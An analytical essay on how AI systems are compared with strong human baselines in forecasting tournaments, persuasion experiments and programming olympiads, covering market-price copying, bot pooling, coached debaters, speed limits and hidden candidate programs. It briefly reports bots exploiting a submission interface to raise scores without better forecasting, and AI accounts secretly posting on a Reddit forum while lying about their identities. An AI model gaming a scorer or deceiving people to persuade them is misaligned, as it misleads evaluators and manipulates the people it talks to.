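For each market question, entrants on the main leaderboard also see the market price from ten days before the deadline. Some models do little more than repeat it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and Good Judgment complains that such scores don't measure a model's own forecasting.

Dominus compared the institute's own test runs with and without the market price. The typical market index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the second score is barely better than answering 50% every time. Submitting the price itself would have scored about 70.9. Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's index was 76.6 and the superforecasters' was 75.6, so the disputed lead is one point, while seeing the price raised the typical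 index by 16.6 points.

But the superforecasters also saw prices on all 90 of their market questions, and some wrote that they had used them. One thought a price of 36% was "about right". Showing the price therefore creates less of an imbalance than Good Judgment's complaint suggests. Copying the price in the prompt also can't fully explain Cassi's score, because Cassi's estimated score is better than that of the more recent price from the day of the deadline, which the adjusted score uses for comparison.

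The AI systems may have had more recent prices than the superforecasters. A system with web access can look up the latest price in the final hours before the deadline, while a superforecaster who answered early in the survey could not have known it. On 3,175 questions, the price on the deadline had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the price ten days earlier. The difference of 0.0076 is larger than Cassi's lead. Outside teams do not publish their prompts, so it is unclear how many of them use late prices.

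### One system against a crowd

Other readers have thought the benchmark too hard on the AI. One commenter on *How well can large language models predict the future* objected to comparing one model with a crowd's median, and proposed comparing one model with one superforecaster or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters. This was a good objection for entries that consisted of a single call to a single model, but it applies much less to Cassi, whose forecasts already come from an ensemble.

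The commenter also asked whether the best model was better than the best individual superforecaster. FutureEval makes both kinds of comparison, and the results differ noticeably.

### Ten Pros and ten bots

Metaculus picks its Pro Forecasters for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In spring 2026, ten of them answered 99 questions that were also open to the bots, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus gave the Pros three days for each question and let the bots forecast during the last 90 minutes. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.

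Metaculus chose ten of the 173 bots for the bot team by their results on questions that the Pros did not answer. Any luck that helped a bot get chosen therefore did not count in the comparison itself, which removes the selection problem that affects Cassi's lead. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts by the same rule, using the median for yes-or-no questions, a median rescaled to add up to 100% for multiple-choice questions, and the average of the forecast distributions for numerical questions.

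The score for each question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome:

$$\text{head-to-head score}=100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

If the bots forecast 55%, the Pros forecast 50% and the event happens, the bots score about 9.5. If it doesn't happen, they score about −10.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
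|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1, implied by p = 0.935 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did (in relative terms, using a geometric average). By spring 2026, the shortfall was a little over 1%. Metaculus ran no comparison with Pros in between, so it is unclear whether the gap narrowed gradually or all at once.

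*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest score as −0.26, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the test was the same kind as in spring, that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2, which gives the interval in the table. The summer score is the closest yet to zero, but it is less precise than the spring score, and the change between them was not significant (p = 0.784). Either team could still be several points better than the other.

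The spring results also varied by question. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots led by 3.47 on numerical questions but trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from these small groups. Still, ForecastBench scores only probabilities of yes-or-no events, and the Pros kept more of their lead on that type of question.

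Good Judgment's July critique said that Metaculus's Pros had beaten the bots "by a large margin" every time. That was a fair summary of the four comparisons then available, but in September *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the Pros' lead had almost disappeared in the spring results. This bears on the company's argument about ForecastBench, because FutureEval's human forecasts are fresh and the Pros can read one another's forecasts and discuss each question in comments. ForecastBench's stale human baseline and lack of teamwork are therefore probably not the whole explanation for parity there. The comparison is loose, since Metaculus's Pros are a different group of people and FutureEval's questions all resolve within a few months.

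### Individual rankings and the gain from pooling

The Pros look much stronger individually. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together on the 99 spring questions, Pros took the top nine places, and only two bots finished ahead of the tenth Pro. The bot cassi, presumably from the company that leads ForecastBench, came 14th, behind all ten Pros. In summer, Pros took the top four places but only six of the top ten.

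In spring, the average Pro was well ahead of the average good bot, even though the two teams nearly tied. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how pooling closed the gap. Metaculus ranks individuals by peer score, which measures how much better someone did than everybody else. The difference between two peer scores on the same questions is close to a head-to-head score. The ten Pros averaged 22.6 points a question, and the six members of the bot team that made the top 20 averaged 18.0, so the typical Pro was ahead by about 4.6 points.

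The top bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5, about 2.1 below the average Pro. Against the pooled Pro team, though, the top bot scored −4.51. Pooling must therefore have been worth around 2.4 points to the Pros. For the bot team to finish only 1.25 behind, pooling must have been worth about 5.8 to the bots. In the terms of the earlier identity:

$$-1.25\approx(18.0-22.6)+(5.8-2.4)$$

These figures are approximate because some bots skipped questions and the estimate leaves out the four team members that ranked below 20th. Including those four would probably increase both the raw gap and the bots' gain. Metaculus applied the same rule to both teams, but it seems clear that the rule helped the bots more, by these estimates more than twice as much.

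One likely reason is that the Pros could see each other's forecasts. Each forecast already contained some of what the others knew, so the median had less to add. The individual ranking therefore slightly overstates how well the Pros would have done alone. The bots worked separately, with different models, searches and bugs, and a median usually removes one member's mistake. The maker of one open-source bot traced an 80-point loss on a single question to a units error.

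Adding more bots helps only up to a point. In spring, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 in Metaculus's comparison of team sizes, and larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Picking the best ten improved the bots' result by almost 12 points, far more than the 0.26 that separated the ten-bot team from the Pros. Metaculus regards the selection as a qualifying tournament, similar to the way it chose the Pros. A median of everyone who entered would not be a sensible match for ten people with excellent records, but the all-bot score does show that "bots have caught up with Pros" is true only of a small selected group and not of the typical entry.

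### How much help the bots get

Metaculus enters dozens of its own simple bots, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the work developers do around it. Most run a search, share a prompt of about thirty lines, forecast five times and submit the combined result, so even the simple bots use some ensembling.

For a long time, the simple bots were nearly good enough to win. One came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. The best simple bot came 14th out of 134 that fall and 18th out of 173 the following spring. After the fall tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 developers and concluded that scaffolds make a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model.

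Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good scaffold is worth around nine months of progress in the underlying models. The estimate comes from the fall 2025 tournament, in which the five best bots with scaffolds beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Scores for leading models were rising by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals roughly six to twelve months of progress. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because Metaculus selected the five bots after seeing the results, and winners tend to have been lucky as well as good.

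More reasoning also improves the bots' scores. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and the version that did more scored higher in every pair. With GPT-5.1, the scores were 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 with less. That difference is larger than the raw gap between the average Pro and the average bot on the team, so a comparison that ran the models at an ordinary setting could easily have put the Pros well ahead.

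Recalibration has a smaller effect. Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from two earlier quarters, which improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. The first improvement is two and a half times the AIA Forecaster's, but the bots and questions were different, and weaker bots may have had more to correct.

It is less clear which of these techniques now separate good bots from bad. Metaculus received responses to its spring 2026 survey from 58 bot makers, 48 of whom had competed in the main tournament. It tested whether 33 features of their bots correlated with performance, and none did significantly after correction for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation, at 0.42. Several bot makers disagreed about whether pushing forecasts towards 0 or 1 was worthwhile.

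### Where FutureEval is still uneven

FutureEval's human forecasters get some help that the bots do not. Metaculus chooses the Pros by hand from a large site with years of records, while a bot qualifies on the results of a single season. The Pros also have three days and work alongside each other. Metaculus says they use language models too, so their score is no longer a purely human baseline.

The timing may favour the bots. They forecast in the last hour and a half, with the latest news, and Metaculus scores the forecast standing when the question closes. A Pro who forecasts on the first day and does not update it misses two days of information.

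On numerical questions, bots submit their distributions through a programming interface, whereas people have to shape them on a screen. Some developers used the programming interface to put all their probability on whole numbers when the answer had to be a whole number, which raised their scores without any better forecasting. Metaculus now converts such questions to a different format when it notices them. Its system also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst answers. The human interface prevents these forecasts too.

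Neither team's combined forecast is recalibrated at the end, but developers can build recalibration or caps into their bots. Among prize winners in the fall 2025 survey, 38% set a minimum and maximum for their bots' forecasts. The Pros have to make any such corrections themselves. Platt scaling improved the superforecasters' median in Alur and colleagues' analysis, so it might improve the Pros' median too. With a gap of 0.26 points, even a small gain would be noticeable. But the bots' median might gain more, because ten bots that search separately may share less information than ten people who read each other's comments.

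## Persuasion: giving the human side pay, preparation and coaching

The forecasting contests compare AI systems with people who have excellent records, but studies of persuasion have usually used weaker human opponents. In a typical study, a language model and a group of people argue for the same positions, and researchers measure how much each changes other people's minds. The human persuaders have often been crowd workers from websites such as Prolific, with little preparation and nothing to gain by succeeding, so an AI can beat them without being especially persuasive.

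Averaging and recalibration hardly matter in persuasion studies, because nobody can merge ten conversations into one. The human and AI arms differ mainly in how much the people earn, how long they prepare and practise, and how fast each side can write.

A few studies have used stronger opponents. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) matched Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 written debates. Independent raters gave the model a win rate of 51.2% and ranked it 6th of the 21 debaters. But these raters were spectators, and judging who won a debate is different from changing one's mind in a conversation.

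### Paying both sides

A simple way to strengthen the human side is to pay people for results. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people, 354 of them as persuaders and the rest as quiz takers. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers, on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Persuaders chatted with them during the quiz and earned money when the quiz taker chose an assigned answer. The researchers chose at random whether that answer was right or wrong. Some quiz takers chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a person.

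Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when Claude was persuading them and 59.9% of the time when a person was, a difference of 7.6 points (95% interval 4.7 to 10.6). Claude's lead was 3.5 points when the persuader argued for the correct answer and 10.3 points when the persuader argued for the wrong one. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not.

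The payments address the objection that the human persuaders had no reason to try, but not the limits on their information. The rules barred web search and AI tools, so on a trivia question a person had only their memory, while Claude could draw on everything it had learned in training. The study also had no unpaid persuaders, so it cannot show how much the payments improved the human persuaders' performance.

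The AI's lead disappears when results are averaged across studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It measured the effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093.

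This apparent parity is a pooled average of studies with different results, so it is a poor guide to any particular set-up. About 76% of the variation among the estimates reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, one of the seven, the overall lead works out to a g of about 0.38.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the results depended on the model, the topic or the format (a single message or a conversation). None made a significant difference by itself. Together they explained 82% of the variance between studies, and in that combined analysis single messages favoured the AI by 0.49 less than conversations did. But the analysis fits six coefficients to 12 estimates, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted. It also makes GPT-3 models look more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

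The meta-analysis did not record how much the human persuaders earned or how well they had prepared, so it can't show whether the AI's lead shrinks when people try harder. It is also dated, since five of its 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and the newest model it includes is Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### From crowd workers to coached debaters

The best evidence on human effort comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and gave some groups of human persuaders far more help than others.

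In the first three experiments, each recipient rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Recipients did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers measured each group's effect against a control group that chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

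| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation and practice | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople selected by tournament | £24 an hour, about £8 bonus per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
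| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 bonus per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice, choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 bonus per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours' paid preparation and 7 hours' practice in total, coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

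The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 Prolific workers who had competed in a four-round tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted to choose the ten proposals they expected to argue best.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters, the strongest human group, was half its lead over random laypeople. A study that compared the AI only with random laypeople, as much of the earlier research did, would have correctly reported that the AI was ahead, but not how much smaller its lead was over stronger opponents.

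The table can't isolate the effect of each kind of help, because the groups differ in several ways at once. The selected laypeople, for example, were better paid and more practised, but they were also better persuaders to begin with. Pay alone does not seem to explain much. The canvassers earned more than four times the debaters' hourly rate and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they did slightly worse than the selected laypeople.

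Coaching is easier to assess, because the same debaters argued about the same issues before and after it. The researchers built a tool that let the debaters chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their past conversations had shifted the recipient's views. It could also show what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations. The debaters used the tool in two four-hour sessions.

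After coaching, the debaters' messages were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims, which implies a rise from about 3.0 to 4.6 claims per conversation. Their effect on recipients rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The two leads in the table suggest a gain of half a point, but they come from different analyses. When Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the first two experiments together, the lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points instead of 4.6, which puts the reduction after coaching at 1.9 points. The direct before-and-after comparison is probably the best guide.

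Picking the best individuals would not have helped much either. The researchers made 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9. They adjusted each estimate towards the group's average, which makes sense when a debater has held only about 20 conversations but could hide an exceptional person. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 were significantly better than the AI at the 5% level, fewer than the 16 or so that chance would produce if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

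### Holding the AI to human speed

In the first experiment, the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second. The second experiment tested how much these differences mattered by including a constrained AI, which had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models did not follow instructions about length very precisely. The researchers therefore changed the requested length every day to bring each model's overall average towards the debaters' average:

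$$\ell_t=\frac{\bar E-p_t\bar M_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $\bar E$ is the debaters' average message length, $\bar M_t$ is the model's average so far, $p_t$ is the share of the planned sample already collected, and $\ell_t$ is the length to request next. If the target is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, the formula gives 45 words for the rest. The constrained AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds, compared with 59 words and 110 seconds for the coached debaters.

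At this pace, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Either side could still be more than a point better, but the original lead is well outside that interval. The constraint reduced the AI's performance by 4.2 points, about four times the estimated benefit of coaching the debaters.

The tie depended on both helping the humans and slowing the AI. At full speed, the AI led random laypeople by 8.2 points, so subtracting the 4.2 points attributed to speed would still leave it about 4 points ahead. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different experiments, but it suggests that speed accounts for all of the AI's lead over the best-prepared people and only about half of its lead over ordinary people.

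Hackenburg and colleagues think speed helps because it lets the AI present more information. The unconstrained AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Recipients rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower than the unconstrained AI on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only six or seven points lower on feeling understood and on enjoyment. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

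However, the number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness, because the constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or a dozen facts squeezed into short messages may be less convincing than the same facts with some explanation. The researchers also limited length and speed together, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

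### Is speed an unfair advantage?

The essay *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, by a former competitive debater, describes AI as winning with equal time but not with equal speed and message length. It calls the overall picture mixed and mostly dependent on what one considers a fair comparison.

On one view, the AI's speed is an unfair advantage, like giving one student several times as long to write an exam answer. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking, so a reply as long as the AI's would take them more than eight minutes, over half of a typical conversation. They also train for spoken contests, and most people talk several times faster than 34 words a minute. Matching the AI's message length and pace to the debaters' therefore gives a better test of who argues well.

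The chat interface slowed people down further because it did not let them paste text or start typing while waiting for a reply. The researchers reasonably disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human arm, but this also stopped debaters with hours of paid research from pasting in paragraphs they had written beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed people compared with settings where they can use prepared answers. None of the experiments let debaters paste from their own files, which would have tested the effect of speed by making the humans faster.

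On the other view, speed is part of what makes the AI persuasive. A campaign that used an AI to message voters would have no reason to make it wait 92 seconds before each reply. The recipient spends about a quarter of an hour either way, and the AI does more in that time. If people find an argument convincing because it contains more relevant facts, finding and writing down those facts quickly is a real persuasive skill, and limiting the AI's speed removes what the study was meant to measure.

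These views apply to different questions. The 4.1-point lead is the relevant figure for a campaign choosing between an AI and paid staff to send text messages, although the staff could probably paste text. The tie is more relevant to the question of whether AI writes better arguments of a given length. Neither result is much evidence about a spoken debate, where people would be faster and their voice and manner could also matter.

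Even as a test of arguing skill, the tie may be slightly unfair to the AI. The models had instructions to rely on facts and evidence, a strategy that had worked best when there was no length limit. A different approach might work better in 50-word messages. The debaters, by contrast, had practised under the experiment's limits.

### Where the AI's strategy came from

The AI began with the results of a much larger search for good persuasive strategies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults took part in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations with language models. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each conversation. Some strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the recipient's moral values, or listening at length before arguing, came from research on human persuasion.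 Another was just an instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

An instruction to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving recipients by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Averaged across the experiments, its estimated gain over the basic instruction was 2.29 points (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75), and the next-best strategy gained 1.37. With samples this large, luck should have inflated the top result only slightly. The moral and listening strategies did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

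That gain is about half of the AI's 4.6-point lead over the elite debaters. If the newer models gained as much, giving them the basic instruction instead would have cut the lead to a little over 2 points. The cut might have been larger, because the most persuasive models in the 2025 experiments gained more than average from the information strategy. So a substantial part of the lead may come from researchers' earlier work to find the right instructions.

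Coaching gave the debaters some of the benefit of that work. They could read the AI's instructions and study its replies, and for the first time they received feedback on how persuasive they had been. But the researchers had chosen the strategy for a system that can write 294 words in under a second, and nobody ran a similar search for the best strategy for a person typing 50 words at a time.

The limited evidence suggests that relying on facts works for human persuaders too. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or listening than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. Human persuaders who made more factual claims also tended to do better. The persuaders chose their own approaches, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

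To search properly for human strategies, researchers might test eight of them in 1,000 conversations each, which would take nearly 1,900 hours at 14 minutes a conversation. Those 8,000 conversations would be almost four times as many as the debaters held in both experiments. A model can hold many conversations at once, so it is much easier to bring an AI near its limit than to do the same for people, even when researchers are generous to the human side.

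The AI may have had room to improve too. The 2025 experiments also tested a best-of-k method, in which a second model picked the most promising of 12 or 20 replies at every turn. It added 2.32 points for openly available models but only 0.63 on average for leading commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' replies varied less. The 2026 experiments apparently did not use this method, and using it could have increased the AI's lead slightly.

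*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) argues that experiments in general may understate what AI systems can do. In a test by OpenAI, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When researchers in Zurich secretly let the model post in the forum, it reached about the 98th percentile. The two tests measured success differently, so the gap between them doesn't reliably show how much the first test understated the model's persuasiveness. The secret accounts also lied about their identities, for instance by posing as a trauma counsellor, which an ethical experiment could not allow.

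Linch still doubts that AI is as persuasive as professionals outside the experiments, because its visible effects there seem smaller than the results would suggest. Linch notes that the researchers kept giving the debaters more help and restricting the AI further until the two sides tied. This is true of the second experiment and limits what the tie shows, but it doesn't affect the AI's leads at full speed.

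### Fundraising against professional canvassers

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Recipients talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1).

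The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes, but unlike the debaters they had no paid preparation, practice conversations or coaching. The AI again used a strategy that had done well in earlier research, this time explaining what a donation would achieve. This experiment did not include a constrained AI, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from speed. Linch also points out that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to larger donations.

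The AI's advantage faded over the following months. In September 2026, the researchers contacted recipients from all four experiments again. Among those who answered about the policy proposals, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead was down to 1.5 points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4). In the fundraising experiment, recipients received another £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it the recipients donated.

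## Programming contests: thousands of candidate programs and relaxed submission limits

The persuasion researchers had to invent limits for their AI, but programming contests already limit time and attempts. AI developers usually say that their systems kept to the same limits as the human contestants. However, the organisers designed those limits for people. The rules cap or penalise the programs a contestant submits, but not those a contestant writes and discards beforehand, and an AI system can discard thousands.

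### What the contests count

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for individual high-school students. Under the IOI's *Contest Rules* for 2025, they compete on two days and have five hours each day to solve three problems. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, split among subtasks that range from easy special cases to the full problem. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. They see how each one scored and keep their best result on every subtask, so a failed submission only uses up one of the 50.

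At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students have five hours and share one computer. The 2025 finals had 12 problems, and a program earned credit only if it passed every hidden test. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, with ties broken by penalty time:

$$\text{penalty time}=\sum_{\text{solved problems}}(t_i+20\,w_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of minutes from the start of the contest until the team submits a correct program for problem $i$, and $w_i$ is the number of wrong programs it submitted for that problem before that. Wrong submissions add no penalty time if the team never solves the problem, according to Ateneo's *Contest Rules* for an ICPC regional round.

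### From 10,000 submissions to 50

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming problems. The model attempted the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) problems during the contest. It had ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem, the same as the students.

The system treated each subtask as a separate problem and wrote 10,000 candidate programs for it. (OpenAI's description of the live contest gives 10,000 per problem instead.) To sort the candidates, the model wrote programs that produced random test inputs and validators that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's constraints. The system collected 256 inputs that at least 75% of the validators accepted, ran every candidate on them, and clustered the candidates with identical outputs.

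It then scored the clusters using a learned estimate of each program's quality, with deductions for failing the public examples, for errors on the generated inputs and for programs already submitted from the same cluster. OpenAI had tuned the weight of each factor by simulating earlier olympiads. The system cycled through the subtasks from hardest to easiest, submitting the top program from the top cluster each time and dropping any subtask that already had full marks.

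This earned 213 points out of 600, which put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile. Fifty submissions picked at random would have averaged 156, so selection added 57 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, without any selection, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

The score under the relaxed limit was 149 points higher than the score with the selection pipeline. The 362 points measure coverage, since the official tests identified the correct programs. A student could hardly use the same allowance, because 10,000 submissions would take almost seven days at one a minute, the fastest pace allowed at the 2026 olympiad.

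The same paper reports that OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 395.64 on these problems within the normal limit of 50 submissions. OpenAI ran this test after the olympiad, but the model's training data ended before it. The system generated 1,024 candidates per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. So OpenAI first needed relaxed rules to reach a gold-medal score but soon reached one under the official rules, though its system still chose its submissions from a large pool.

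Some of the steps in these pipelines are ordinary practice for human contestants. On the contest website Codeforces, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 by itself, 2092 when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the public examples, and 2214 with the full selection strategy. Contestants can run the examples before they submit, so 2092 is probably a fairer starting point than 1807. The full strategy added 122 points to that.

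### OpenAI and Google at the 2025 contests

OpenAI entered the online AI track of the 2025 IOI, with the human time limits and 50 submissions per problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system would have placed sixth among the 330 human participants. OpenAI used several general-purpose models and trained none of them for the contest. A light scaffold used another model and a simple rule to choose which programs to submit. According to Blockchain.News's summary of an OpenAI post, the system fetched the problems and submitted its programs without direct supervision by the organisers.

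A month later, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC finals, while the best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the system chose its own submissions, with no special scaffold for the contest, and that its first submission was correct on 11 problems. The last problem took nine submissions. OpenAI also said that the system had the same five hours as the students and that an official ICPC judge evaluated its programs alongside theirs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

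Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems. Lin and Cheng (2025) explain in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that the model started ten minutes after the students and competed remotely under ICPC rules. Several agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and revised their work based on all the attempts. The ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were correct but did not review the system that produced them.

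Both systems made a similar number of scored submissions to strong human teams. OpenAI's system made 20 for the 12 problems it solved. Gemini made 17 for the ten it solved, according to a commenter in a Codeforces thread started by jonathanirvings. The scoreboard hosted by UT Austin (2025) shows that the teams in 7th to 13th place, which solved nine problems each, made between 11 and 20.

The number of hidden attempts is unknown, and the same commenter asked how many solutions the systems had generated. Another commenter was suspicious of the announcements' statement that OpenAI's team was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". The phrase doesn't specify which restrictions OpenAI avoided. It might refer only to the shared computer, or to a more important restriction.

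### Choosing 50 submissions from thousands

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have published much more about their hidden attempts. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 IOI problems. They kept the number of submissions at 50 per problem and varied only the number of candidates. The system scored 332.27 with 50 candidates per subtask and 446.75 with 5,000, which was above the gold threshold of 438.3.

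The extra hidden attempts added 114 points, but only because the system could choose well among them. Its selection method resembles o1-ioi's and includes a tournament in which the model compares programs from different clusters two at a time. Submitting programs at random from the same pool of 5,000 scored 300.10, and submitting those with the longest reasoning scored 277.36, even though a similar rule had been enough for o3.

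Other systems generate new candidates after seeing how their earlier submissions scored. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which introduced a family of NVIDIA models, notes that the IOI limits submissions but does not explicitly limit how many programs a model may generate to prepare them. Its 14-billion-parameter model generated 20 candidates before each of up to 50 submissions and scored 343.37 on the 2025 problems, enough for a silver medal.

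Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, raised the number to 40 candidates per round and scored 439.28, one point above the gold threshold. They say their method works under the IOI's official rules, but they allow 50 rounds for each subtask, while the IOI's limit applies to a whole problem, which can have up to 12 subtasks. It is therefore unclear whether the system stayed within the limit, and with a margin of one point, that could determine whether it earned gold.

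NVIDIA researchers then tested a system called Ultra-CC during the 2026 IOI, before the problems became public. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) reports a score of 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best student. Ultra-CC worked in five rounds of ten submissions per problem. It generated up to 200 candidate programs before each of the first four rounds and up to 1,000 before the last.

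| System and contest | Candidate programs | Submissions allowed | Score | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, IOI 2024 | 10,000 per subtask | 50 per problem | 213 | About 360 |
| o1-ioi, relaxed limit | 10,000 per problem | 10,000 per problem | 362.14 | About 360 |
| o3, IOI 2024 | 1,024 per problem | 50 per problem | 395.64 | About 360 |
| gpt-oss-120b, IOI 2025 | 5,000 per subtask | 50 per problem | 446.75 | 438.3 |
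| Nemotron-Cascade 2, IOI 2025 | 40 per round | 50 rounds per subtask | 439.28 | 438.3 |
| Ultra-CC, IOI 2026 | Up to 1,800 per problem | 50 per problem | 535.4 | 361.12 |

The NVIDIA team accepted worse candidate programs to get more of them. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%, but let it generate text 3.7 times as fast. The live run used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors. Ficek and colleagues say that the result compares whole systems under the same time and submission limits, and is not an equal-resource comparison with people. They also note that the IOI did not supervise the run.

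In five later runs, a standard version of the pipeline averaged 521.72, but its lowest score, 495.0, was just below the best student's. *From code to reasoning* (Raxmatullayeva, 2026) gives the number of contestants as 386, so the best student is a very demanding human baseline for a single AI run.

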